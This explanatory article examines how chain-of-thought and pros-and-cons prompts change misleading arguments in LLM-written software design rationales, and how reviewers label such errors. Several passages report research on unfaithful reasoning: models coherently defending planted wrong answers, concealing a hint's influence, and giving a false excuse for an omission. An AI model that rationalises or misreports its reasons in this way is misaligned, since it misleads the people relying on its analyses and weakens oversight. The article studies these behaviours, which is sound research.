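# Chain-of-thought prompting and misleading content in technical analyses written by language models

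## Technical analyses, step-by-step prompts and misleading content

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text it receives. Software teams use language models to write code and technical analyses, such as the case for a database, a comparison of two protocols, or the reasons for a design the team has already chosen. Some arguments in these analyses are wrong, and some are true but mislead the reader. One countermeasure that takes little effort is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write out intermediate steps before its conclusion. For a design decision, the model can list the advantages, then list the disadvantages, and then weigh the two.

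In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to explain a design decision taken from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Parts of an application needed different versions of .NET, Microsoft's framework for building software, and the decision was to run them as separate processes, each with its own memory. The model answered that separate processes can "utilize system resources more efficiently" and that the whole system would therefore perform better. The answer omitted that processes must pack data into a form they can send to each other and unpack it on arrival, which takes time. When the prompt asked for advantages and disadvantages first, this delay appeared among the disadvantages and the conclusion was more accurate.

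This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their result. Their full comparison (the architecture study) covers three prompting methods and 100 software design decisions.

Developers ask models this kind of question. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 conversations about software design that developers had with ChatGPT and shared on GitHub. The conversations contained 376 design tasks, 52 of which concerned architecture, such as how to divide a system into parts, which style to adopt, and the trade-offs of each alternative. Because these developers chose to publish their chats, the counts are weak evidence about developers in general. The study also surveyed 65 practitioners, whose most significant complaint was that the models write too much. The limitations they reported also included incorrect code.

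### Prompts, steps and reasoning models

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) call a prompt few-shot if it contains a few worked examples of the task, and zero-shot if it only describes the task.

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a few-shot method. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a forerunner, the "scratchpads" on which models wrote intermediate computations. Then Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps written out, and found that very large models solved more mathematical and commonsense problems. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step". This raised one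 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems but brought no gain on commonsense questions.

Both teams counted correct final answers, and an arithmetic problem has only one. An argument for a software design contains several points that can each be right or wrong, so the early results don't settle whether step-by-step prompts improve such arguments.

The architecture study uses "zero-shot" for a prompt with no examples and no steps. Its chain-of-thought prompt contains no examples either, so Kojima and colleagues would have called it zero-shot too. Probably more important, the study's chain-of-thought prompt dictates content, unlike "Let's think step by step". A model can think step by step about a design without mentioning a drawback, but it can't follow an instruction to analyse the disadvantages without naming some. "Pros-and-cons template" is a more exact name for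 such a prompt.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then, the difference between plain and step-by-step prompts has become less sharp. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult science questions. Two of the three reasoning models gained around 3% from an instruction to think step by step, and the third lost about as much. Many of the other models already wrote out some steps when the prompt didn't specify an answer format. The five models in the architecture study predate this change, and none is a reasoning model.

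### Design rationale and arguments

A design rationale consists of the arguments that explain why someone made a design decision. Some authors also include the problem and the rejected alternatives. Zhou and colleagues keep the problem and the decision separate from the rationale, which they define as one or more arguments, each giving one perspective on the decision, such as an advantage, a disadvantage or a trade-off.

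One case comes from a discussion about OpenZiti, a piece of networking software. A user proposed a way for machines to find each other without leaving ports open to the public internet, where attackers can flood them with traffic. The user gave four arguments. First, the service that introduces the machines to each other runs separately, so a break-in there would not compromise the sensitive parts. Second, there are many such services, and an attacker would struggle to flood them all at once. Third, if they all failed, existing connections would continue. Fourth, only one port has to stay open, on a service that can be down for hours without much harm. In an evaluation, these arguments count as four units, and a reviewer can accept some and reject others.

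Much of this reasoning never gets written down, because developers lack the time or the motivation. Some teams keep architecture decision records, short files that each state a context, a decision and its consequences, but these have gaps too. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer collected 1,060 of these records for *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026). They describe two from a publishing system for GOV.UK, the British government's website. Record 9 documents a decision to store every edition of a document in the application's own database. This depends on the decision in record 2 to have a local store, but record 9 never refers to record 2. In a sample of 60 records, the annotators (two language models) agreed on the type of 58 such dependencies, 16 of which were unwritten. A model that can supply missing reasons would be useful, but it could also supply wrong ones, and readers would have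 no record to check them against.

### Four kinds of fault

An invented example helps to separate the ways a model's technical analysis can go wrong. An online shop puts a cache, a fast store that keeps copies of recent results, in front of its product database. A model writes an analysis that argues for this design.

The text might state that with a cache, customers always see the current price. This is false, because the cache can keep serving an old price until its copy expires. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, a term for any statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources.

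Or the text might state that the cache answers a repeated request forty times faster than the database does. Even if the figure is right, many readers will wrongly conclude that the shop is about to become much faster when most visitors open pages that nobody has opened recently. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "paltering" for literally true statements that are meant to mislead, and gives the example of presenting an investment fund's strong past returns without its high risks. Whether a language model can mean to do anything is disputed, but the shop's engineers end up with the same wrong conclusion either way.

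A third version of the text lists faster pages, less load on the database and a smaller hosting bill. Each claim is true, but the text as a whole misleads because it doesn't mention outdated prices. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that misleading omissions rarely change a headline's topic and instead distort its perspective or implications. That makes them hard to notice for anyone who checks only whether the text is on topic.

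A model can slant a text without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, all true by stipulation. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it consistently changed their order and wording. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the phrasing favoured the goal, as "just $8,900" does compared with a plain maximum of $8,900. A team that asks a model to justify a decision the team has already made is arguably setting a mild goal of the same kind.

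The remaining fault is a claim that nobody can check: "the cache makes the shop more robust in many situations." A reviewer can't judge whether it is true without knowing what the shop is more robust against and in which situations. Liang and colleagues distinguish two varieties of this fault, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement and confident assertions without evidence.

Studies often use one label for false statements, true statements that invite a false conclusion, and slanted omissions. In the architecture study, the label "misleading" covers any argument with an incorrect or misleading perspective, while arguments too vague to judge have a separate label. The .NET answer shows why a single label is tempting, since a reviewer would struggle to pick just one of the three faults. It includes the claim that separate processes *can* use resources more efficiently, which may be true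 in some systems, but it omits the overhead of exchanging data and ends with a false conclusion about performance.

However, a reviewer who applies the single label to one argument at a time can only label arguments that appear in the text. The three arguments in the one-sided text about the cache are all correct, so the reviewer would count no misleading arguments in it.

Other papers classify misleading content differently. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which concerns code for predicting risks in fields like child welfare, an answer is misleading if it makes a false statement about its code, either by claiming to estimate the intended quantity when the code estimates something else or by misdescribing the code. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) has separate labels for omissions and incorrect content, and an answer can receive both.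 *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for an automatic checker of clinical notes, under which information missing from a note was not an error. The one-sided text about the cache would pass that checker and would be labeled an omission under the expert schema, while a reviewer in the architecture study could judge it either way.

### Precision, recall and F1

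Many evaluations also use measures that compare the model's arguments with those of human experts, without judging whether the arguments contain errors.

Suppose the shop's engineers gave two reasons for the cache: repeated page views load faster, and the team already knows how to run the software. The model's text contains five arguments.

| Argument in the model's text | Did the engineers give it? | Is it correct? |
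|---|---|---|
| Repeated page views load faster | Yes | Yes |
| The database handles fewer requests | No | Yes |
| Popular pages stay readable during a short database failure | No | Yes |
| The shop can put off buying a larger database server | No | Yes |
| Every customer always sees the current price | No | No |

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the experts also gave, here 1 out of 5, or 0.20. Recall is the share of the experts' arguments that turn up in the model's text: 1 out of 2, or 0.50, because the point about the team's experience is missing. F1 combines the two into one number, twice their product divided by their sum:

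F1 = (2 × 0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 + 0.50) ≈ 0.29

F1 lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a text can't score high by doing well on only one measure.

Precision is 0.20 even though four of the five arguments are correct. Three of the correct ones match no expert argument, so the measure counts them the same way as the false claim about prices. At the same recall, a text with more arguments has lower precision. If each argument matches at most one on the other side, precision equals recall multiplied by the number of expert arguments and divided by the number of model arguments (0.50 × 2 / 5 = 0.20). With two expert arguments and five from the model, precision can't rise above 0.40 however good the text is.

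The real figures are similar to the invented ones. Experts in the architecture study gave 1.98 arguments per decision on average, while the models gave 4.55 with the plain prompt and more with the other methods. At 4.55 arguments per decision, even a text that included every expert argument would have a precision of only about 0.44, and the measured precision was 0.278. Reviewers judged roughly 64% of the arguments to be correct contributions that the experts hadn't made. This is less surprising given that half of the cases come from Stack Overflow, where a person who answers a question has no reason to list every advantage of the answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fall in precision does not imply a fall in quality.

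Low precision is more informative when the set of possible answers is closed. Sandulu and colleagues gave each model a fixed list of earlier decision records and asked which ones a later decision depended on. The annotators had reviewed the same lists, so a wrong pick was a record they had seen and not selected. Switching on written reasoning in one model, Qwen3.8-27B, raised recall from 0.847 to 0.951 and lowered precision from 0.683 to 0.620. F1 hardly moved, from 0.756 to 0.750, so it does not show that the model found more of the true dependencies and also named more false ones.

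The shop's engineers could not judge from any of these numbers how far to trust the text about the cache. They would first want to know whether a prompt that asks for disadvantages changes the number of errors or only the number of arguments. That depends on who decides what an error is, since a reviewer who labels single arguments and a reviewer who reads for slant can count different numbers of errors on the same page. It is also unclear whether the error rates of two prompts can be compared directly if one yields four or five arguments per decision and the other nearly six.

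## How a pros-and-cons template changes what the model writes

To compare prompts, Zhou and colleagues needed design decisions that developers had already justified in writing. They searched Stack Overflow and GitHub for "architecture" and related words and found 692 Stack Overflow posts, 8,050 GitHub issues (threads that track bugs and feature requests) and 2,546 GitHub discussions. A case qualified only if it stated a problem, a decision and a rationale, and other people had endorsed the decision, for example by accepting or upvoting the answer on Stack Overflow. They excluded posts about computer chip architecture. Fifty of the Stack Overflow posts qualified, and the researchers added the 25 issues and 25 discussions that ranked highest in the search and met the same criteria.

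Every case dates from May 2023 or later, after the training data of all five models ended, so that no model could have read the experts' reasons during training and repeated them. The models are older ones because newer models would have left fewer eligible cases. With OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, only 28 of the Stack Overflow posts would have been recent enough. The five models are gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-0613 from OpenAI, gemini-1.0-pro from Google, llama3-8B from Meta and mistral-7B from Mistral AI. Each model analysed each decision with each of three methods, producing 1,500 texts in total.

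### The two prompts

The plain prompt (the study's zero-shot prompt) and the pros-and-cons template both contain the problem, the developers' decision, and a request for the design rationale "in light of the architecture problem". The template then adds "Let's think step by step" and four steps.

Step 1 is to understand the decision in the context of the problem, which the plain prompt already implies. Step 2 is to list the advantages, which the models tended to supply anyway. Step 3 is to list the disadvantages, which adds new content because only 16% of the analyses from the plain prompt discussed any weakness of the decision. Step 4 is to write a detailed rationale "for choosing this architecture decision" that takes into account both lists and the trade-offs between them.

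The researchers chose the wording of each prompt by trying several versions on 10 of the 100 test decisions. One rejected version of the plain prompt told the model to act as an "architecture decision expert". Testing a prompt on cases used to choose it can inflate the results, but both prompts had this advantage, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

### More arguments, but few more of the experts' own

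The template raised the number of arguments per analysis from 4.55 to 5.77. The longer texts covered more of the experts' arguments, so recall rose from 0.627 to 0.684. Precision fell from 0.278 to 0.237 because most of the additional arguments matched nothing the experts had written. Zhou and colleagues' abstract gives a precision range of 0.267 to 0.278 for the three methods, which leaves out the template's 0.237, so anyone who reads only the abstract will think precision hardly depends on the prompt.

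The averages also hide large differences between the models. The table gives totals over all 100 decisions, for which the experts had supplied 198 arguments.

| Model | Arguments, plain prompt | Arguments, template | Matches with experts, plain prompt | Matches with experts, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 441 | 483 | 117 | 135 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 553 | 614 | 138 | 142 |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 438 | 578 | 129 | 130 |
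| llama3-8B | 399 | 562 | 114 | 132 |
| mistral-7B | 444 | 646 | 123 | 138 |

With the template, the five models together wrote 608 more arguments and matched 56 more of the experts' points, or about one additional match for every eleven added arguments. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote 42 more arguments and matched 18 more points, and it was the only model whose precision rose. gemini-1.0-pro wrote 140 more arguments but matched only one more point. Reviewers judged most of the added arguments that didn't match to be correct, so the texts became broader without coming much closer to the developers' own reasons.

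The template probably also displaced some advantages that gpt-3.5-turbo would otherwise have listed. The model gained only 0.42 arguments per analysis, even though the template made it name disadvantages every time and most plain texts had named none.

The omission of weaknesses under the plain prompt fits a pattern also seen outside software. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for a yes-or-no answer and a brief explanation. On questions of opinion, the models tended to select arguments that supported their answer and often disregarded opposing ones. Across topics, models and settings, the rate of balanced reasoning was mostly zero and never exceeded 0.11. Models seem to make the case for a position when asked to explain it, unless the request also mentions the other side.

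### The separate .NET processes

The .NET application example shows what the third step can do. With the plain prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo left out the time separate processes take to exchange data, and the prompt included no question about the drawbacks of separating them.

The template required the model to name disadvantages, and communication between the processes is an obvious one. The model had already written this down when it reached Step 4, and accounted for it in its conclusion about performance.

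gpt-3.5-turbo could write about this drawback when a prompt asked for drawbacks, so the first text had left out something the model already knew. A template can help with such omissions, but not with drawbacks that the model doesn't know. A single pair of texts can also differ by chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Thin points and long lists

The template also introduced faults. For one GitHub issue, gpt-3.5-turbo listed "increased code complexity" as a disadvantage and briefly mentioned that the architecture would be hard to implement, but it did not explain which parts would become complex or what would result. Almost any change to a system adds some complexity, so an engineer learns little about this design from that point. The model's point about "future reusability" had just as little detail.

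Some lists were also very long. gpt-4-0613 wrote 14 arguments about one Stack Overflow decision, and mistral-7B wrote 10 about one GitHub discussion. Zhou and colleagues found some of these arguments barely relevant and the texts unfocused. The plain prompt caused a different focus problem because it set no requirements for the output. In one case, gemini-1.0-pro drifted from explaining the chosen design to recommending others.

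Neither prompt includes what the developers knew about their project. One team chose Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, for its container image (a package that holds an application and everything it needs to run). The experts mentioned Debian's general advantages, but they also considered the time the team would lose reworking code it had written for other versions of Linux. The models' analyses typically lacked such reasons. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research that help with design depends strongly on how users supply the constraints and the project context. A model that has to name disadvantages without this context will often list ones that fit any project, which may explain the thin points.

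### Five agents and a web search

The third method divides the work among five "agents". Each agent is the same language model with its own role and instructions, and each passes its output to the next.

1. The aspect identifier reads the problem and the decision and picks up to six aspects to analyse. Without this limit, the models listed too many.
2. The information collector writes three search terms for each aspect, takes the top 20 web results for each term, and selects the 10 passages most similar to the problem and the decision.
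3. The aspect analyst analyses each aspect with the help of these passages. Its instructions warn that they may contain errors.
4. The aspect reviewer accepts or corrects each analysis. It doesn't see the passages, because in pilot runs they seemed to bias the review.
5. The trade-off analyst combines the reviewed analyses into a final rationale.

A single rationale can take up to 20 calls to the model, while each of the two prompts takes only one. To keep the experts' answers out of the search results, the researchers discarded any page whose address appeared in their dataset. Copies of those posts on other websites could still have remained in the results and raised the agents' recall somewhat.

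The agents wrote 5.31 arguments per analysis, with a recall of 0.715 and a precision of 0.267. Zhou and colleagues report that recall was 19.8% higher than with the plain prompt, but the increase in their figures, from 0.627 to 0.715, is 14.0%. The agents' analyses contained the fewest misleading arguments.

In one case, the analyst, running on gpt-3.5-turbo, had concluded that a design would improve the efficiency of the system. The reviewer objected that the analysis lacked rigour and had to consider how the system handles simultaneous tasks, manages its resources and copes with growth. The final text discussed these risks and no longer presented the improvement as certain. The error is similar to the one in the .NET example, but the correction is easier to trace because the objection is a separate message that the researchers could read. However, Zhou and colleagues could rarely tell whether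 the passages retrieved by the web search had affected the result.

### Arguing for a decision that someone has already made

Zhou and colleagues say the template leads to better conclusions because the model reasons better when it lists and weighs advantages and disadvantages, and so avoids some errors. However, the prompt already contains the decision that the weighing is supposed to produce. In step 4, the model has to give a rationale for choosing that decision, but it never has to assess whether the decision was right. The model may therefore be rationalising a conclusion it was given instead of reasoning its way to one.

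To some extent, the task is to explain a decision the model already knows. A software architect who writes a design rationale a month after the decision also knows which option was chosen. This becomes a problem if the model distorts or invents facts to make the decision look good.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model to rationalise in order to study the behaviour. Each training prompt included the correct answer and a request for "plausible reasoning" that led to it. The paper describes the resulting reasoning as "inevitably post-hoc". The prompts in the architecture study have much the same form, with a design decision in place of the answer.

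Direct evidence exists for one of the five models, gpt-3.5-turbo. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave it multiple-choice questions and inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. They then asked the model to explain its reasoning and made clear in the prompt that the inserted answer might be wrong. The model settled on the wrong answer 33 percentage points more often than without the insertion.

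Such reasoning can be hard to spot. When prompts steered the model towards a wrong answer on a set of difficult exam questions, Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of its responses defended that answer coherently. One question asked what would most likely produce stronger economic growth. The correct answer was investment tax credits, but the model defended "a falling stock of capital goods" by arguing that businesses might be replacing old equipment with more efficient technology. Each sentence sounds reasonable, and a reader who doesn't know the subject could easily accept the conclusion.

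Models also rationalise without planted answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines how 15 frontier models of its time answered ordinary yes-or-no questions. For some groups of questions, a model leaned towards Yes or No, and its written reasoning supported the answer it leaned towards. Inconsistent recall of facts could produce a similar pattern, but the paper gives several reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation.

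This limits what the architecture study can show about the template. People had endorsed all 100 decisions, so a model that defends every decision it receives will usually be right. Because the study includes no bad decisions, it can't test whether Step 3 would reveal a fatal drawback, or whether Step 4 would then explain it away. The results for gpt-3.5-turbo give some reason to expect that Step 4 would.

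Step 3 of the template discourages the crudest kind of rationalisation, which is to list only the advantages of the chosen option. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, includes this among the faults in reasoning that defends a biased choice. Another fault it lists is mentioning a drawback but dismissing it as "manageable" or "minor" without justification, and nothing in the template prevents that. In an analysis of the .NET design, a model could mention the communication overhead, call it minor, and still promise a faster system.

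Justifications also differ from the reasoning that precedes a decision. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote while deciding a dilemma with the justification they gave for the decision. The justification used a different type of argument on at least one dilemma in five, and it scored lower than the reasoning on almost every measure of argument quality. The texts in the architecture study are all justifications in this sense, because the models never had to make the decision.

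Telling the model to set the decision aside would probably not help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions together with their answers and had it write the reasoning in between. They measured how strongly the visible answer steered the text, and called this trajectory anchoring:

trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

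A token is a word or part of a word, and H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. Suppose eight tokens are equally likely when the model's input doesn't include the answer (3 bits of entropy), and only two are when it does (1 bit). Including the answer then reduces the entropy by 2 bits at that point in the text.

When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer words from the answer appeared in the reasoning, but trajectory anchoring increased. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. Anchoring fell when the model first wrote an abstract outline of the reasoning, with labels such as "plan" and "inference" and no specific values, and then filled it in. The pros-and-cons template also sets an outline in advance, which might slightly reduce anchoring to the architecture decision.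 But all four of its steps refer to that decision, so the reasoning stays close to it throughout.

### Whether the written steps change the conclusion

The developers had already made the decision, but the prompt left open what the analysis would conclude about performance. Zhou and colleagues' explanation could still be right about that conclusion.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which concerns models that act on what they see, explains that written reasoning, including any errors in it, can therefore affect a decision only if the model writes the reasoning first. In the template, the disadvantages come before the final rationale, so a drawback in Step 3 can change what the model writes in Step 4.

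When a more cautious conclusion follows a list of drawbacks, the list may not have caused the caution. The model processes the whole template before it writes anything, including the instruction to weigh advantages against disadvantages. That instruction alone might lead to both the list and the more cautious conclusion. The text would look the same either way, so reading it can't show whether the list affected the conclusion.

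Researchers have tested the influence of written steps more directly, mostly on questions with short answers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before the written steps began. On three of the four tasks, the probe nearly always scored above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing the steps with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

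Cox and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the wrong answer, and the written steps often changed to fit. One model supported its wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi, a footballer, is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Therefore I am. I Think* that when this kind of intervention reversed a reasoning model's choice about whether to use a tool, the written reasoning often rationalised the reversal.

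These results suggest that the written steps often don't affect the answer, but two other results from Cox and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do. First, when the researchers substituted steps with an error that implied the opposite answer, the models often followed the error. Every model did so more than half the time on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though written steps barely improved accuracy there. A model can thus reach an answer without written steps and still change it when it reads wrong ones. Second, on a logical deduction task, written steps raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the probe predicted the answers less well, presumably because the model worked them out as it wrote the steps.

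gpt-3.5-turbo is also easy to sway with text. When Chua and colleagues put an argument for a wrong answer into the prompt, the model chose that answer 67 percentage points more often, about twice the effect of inserting the wrong answer alone. This makes it plausible that a written drawback influenced the conclusion in the .NET example. It also means that a false drawback in Step 3 could spoil a conclusion as easily as a true one improves it.

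A model's written reasoning can influence its answer even when the model doesn't give an honest account of its reasons. In one example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), text planted in a model's reasoning raised concerns about the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience. The model then left Einstein out of an answer that nearly always included him, and explained the omission by claiming that his work mostly predates the twentieth century. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, some models' written steps guided them towards an answer suggested by a hint without ever mentioning the hint.

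Lewis-Lim and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer changed between the start and the end of its written steps. Ordinary chat models, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, changed their answer in 25% of cases. Models trained specifically to reason changed theirs in 24% of cases, but smaller models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model changed theirs in 65%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 32% for Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model. After its last change of answer, Qwen3-4B wrote about 760 more tokens on average.

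The difficulty of the question seems to matter more than the type of model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text two large reasoning models had written so far with their internal activity. On exam questions that mainly require recall, a probe could detect the final answer in that activity long before the text revealed it, but on hard science questions that require several steps, the answer emerged in both at roughly the same pace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which tests models by injecting errors into their reasoning steps, also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty.

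A design decision requires both recall and multi-step reasoning. A model can recall that exchanging data between processes adds overhead. Judging whether that overhead outweighs the gains in a particular application takes several steps, as well as facts about the application that the prompt may not contain. In the .NET example, the template probably helped mostly with recall, since the missing drawback was textbook knowledge. But nobody has run these experiments on design rationales, and it isn't obvious how to adapt them, because a probe can predict a single Yes or No, and a rationale with six arguments has no such answer.

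*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, a standard that is easier to apply to long texts. The researchers argue that models' explanations do help with this. By this standard, the .NET analysis would be informative if a reader could predict from it that the same model will also mention communication overhead when a team wants to split a web application into separate services. A team that uses one model for many design questions would benefit from being able to make such predictions, whatever happens inside the model.

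Under a stricter test from Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a statement in the reasoning was irrelevant to the conclusion if reversing it leaves the conclusion unchanged. To try this on the .NET example, a researcher could stop gpt-3.5-turbo after Step 3, replace the drawback with a claim that the processes exchange data without overhead, and let the model write Step 4. If the model again wrote that performance would improve, the written drawback had made the original conclusion cautious. If the conclusion stayed cautious, the instruction to weigh both sides had probably been enough.

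The edit has to be specific for this to work. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer, so researchers can check for a switch to that answer and not just for a worse result. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests that treat the written reasoning as a whole don't reveal how much each step contributed. Removing all four steps of the template at once would therefore not isolate the effect of the list of disadvantages.

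Zhou and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. Their discussion of the study's limits leaves out internal validity (whether one thing really caused another) because, they say, they did not explore causal relationships. Their comparison does support the claim that the template changed the text, since each model analysed the same decisions with both prompts. Their explanation of how the template improved the conclusions is a hypothesis, which the .NET example illustrates but does not test.

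## How reviewers classify errors in technical text

The number of misleading arguments in a text depends partly on what reviewers mean by "misleading". Zhou and colleagues gave every argument in their 1,500 texts one of four labels:

- Insightful: the argument is correct and valuable, and among the most relevant to the decision.
- Helpful: the argument is correct and contributes to the decision, but may not be the most critical reason for it.
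- Uncertain: the argument is too vague, or has too little context, for a reviewer to tell whether it is correct.
- Misleading: the argument gives an incorrect or misleading perspective.

The researchers found relevance difficult to assess, so they instead counted an argument as insightful if it matched one the human experts gave.

To apply these labels, a reviewer first splits the text into arguments, each with one perspective on the decision. Under the study's definition of an argument, "The cache makes pages faster and takes load off the database" could count as one argument about performance or two about different parts of the system.

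The reviewer then compares each argument with the experts' list, which also takes judgement. In one Stack Overflow case, an expert recommended a way to organise data access in an app, partly because it would separate responsibilities clearly. llama3-8B's analysis mentioned "separation of concerns", a standard term for much the same idea, along with testability and reusability. A person can recognise the match despite the different wording. Zhou and colleagues also tried software that measures text similarity, but the scores on 10 trial analyses were too low to be useful because the models and the experts wrote differently.

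An argument that matches the experts' is insightful. For each of the others, the reviewer decides whether it is clear enough to judge and, if so, whether it is correct. Correct arguments are labeled helpful and incorrect ones misleading. The definitions use relevance to separate insightful arguments from helpful ones, but the reviewer never has to judge relevance directly because the comparison with the experts already determines it.

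### From Stack Overflow posts to single arguments

The labels come from research on a different problem. *Recommending Stack Overflow Posts for Fixing Runtime Exceptions using Failure Scenario Matching* (Mahajan, Abolhassani and Prasad, 2020) presented Maestro, a tool that searches Stack Overflow for the post that best fits an error that has stopped a programmer's Java code. To test it, the researchers collected 78 errors from popular projects and recruited two software professionals to rate the posts that Maestro and seven other tools recommended. The raters didn't know which tool had recommended which post.

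The reviewers rated each post as a whole. They called a post "instrumental" if it described the error precisely and offered a highly effective repair, "helpful" if it gave some insight but no direct solution, and "misleading" if it was highly irrelevant to the error. They used "unavailable" when the tool had recommended nothing.

A post can be accurate and still be misleading in this sense. In one case, a program crashed because it used a variable that had no value. Maestro recommended a post with code that fills a game board with empty squares, because both pieces of code contained a loop and some similar syntax. The post did not help with the crash. One programmer who tried Maestro rated a post as misleading and commented, "Same exception, but totally different context".

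Zhou and colleagues kept the initials I, H, U and M but changed three of the four meanings. "Instrumental" became "insightful", which depends on agreement with experts, and "unavailable" became "uncertain". "Misleading" kept its name but now refers to incorrect rather than irrelevant content. The unit of classification also changed from a whole post to a single argument, so the few percent of arguments rated misleading in the architecture study can't be usefully compared with the 26% of Maestro's results that raters found misleading.

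Once "misleading" was redefined, none of the four labels covered irrelevance. Some arguments in the models' longest lists were correct but barely relevant, and the closest label for them is "helpful". A long list of marginal points can therefore raise the share of arguments labeled helpful.

The "uncertain" label also changed how the scheme works. Mahajan and colleagues deliberately offered no "don't know" option because they considered their raters experienced enough to always decide. The architecture study needed "uncertain", which is much like that option, because its reviewers often lacked information that only a project's developers had. Both studies divide the number of misleading items by the total for all four labels, so a reviewer who calls a doubtful argument uncertain instead of misleading lowers the misleading share for the same text. Reviewers labelled more arguments uncertain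 than misleading with all three prompting methods, so a slightly stricter reading of vague claims could change the misleading count considerably.

### What the four labels miss

The "misleading" label covers both false and slanted arguments, but in discussing the study's limits, Zhou and colleagues describe misleading arguments more narrowly, as those that contain erroneous information. That description would exclude a true statement that suggests a false conclusion.

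The label also doesn't show how serious an error is. A false claim that a system encrypts its passwords and an exaggerated claim that the new code is easier to read each add one to the count, though only the claim about passwords is likely to lead to a data breach.

Agreement with an expert is also a weak test of correctness. Other people had endorsed every decision in the study, but programmers often upvote an answer because its solution works, even if some of its reasons are wrong. Suppose an expert wrote that separate processes save memory, when they usually need more. If a model repeated this mistake, its argument would count as insightful.

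The results suggest that reviewers never overrode the rule. For all 15 combinations of model and method, the number of insightful arguments equals the number of matches with the experts that the reported recall implies. The share of insightful arguments is therefore just precision under another name, and only the other three labels add information. (With the plain prompt, the two averages look slightly different, at 27.4% and 0.278, but the five models' precision values actually average about 0.275.)

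Omitted arguments get no label. An omission lowers recall if the experts mentioned the argument, but otherwise it affects none of the study's figures. These uncounted omissions are probably common, because the experts' short lists must have left out many drawbacks too.

### Errors in programming answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) divided errors more finely in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, which examined 517 answers that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave to Stack Overflow questions. They labelled the answers sentence by sentence, and a sentence could receive several labels. Two of the researchers developed the labels from the answers rather than from an existing scheme. They read some answers, grouped the problems they noticed, and then merged and redefined the labels over several rounds until 19 remained. The labelling took about 216 hours of work.

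The scheme has four main types of error:

- A factual error is an untrue statement about existing knowledge, such as a link that doesn't exist or a claim that a function solves a problem when it doesn't.
- A conceptual error is a failure to understand the question. One user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, keywords that control which parts of a program can use a piece of code. ChatGPT answered with the benefits of encapsulation, the general principle behind these keywords.
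- A code error is an example that doesn't run or doesn't produce the desired output.
- A terminology error is a wrong term or a wrong use of a correct one, such as the heading "perl" above code written in Python, a different language.

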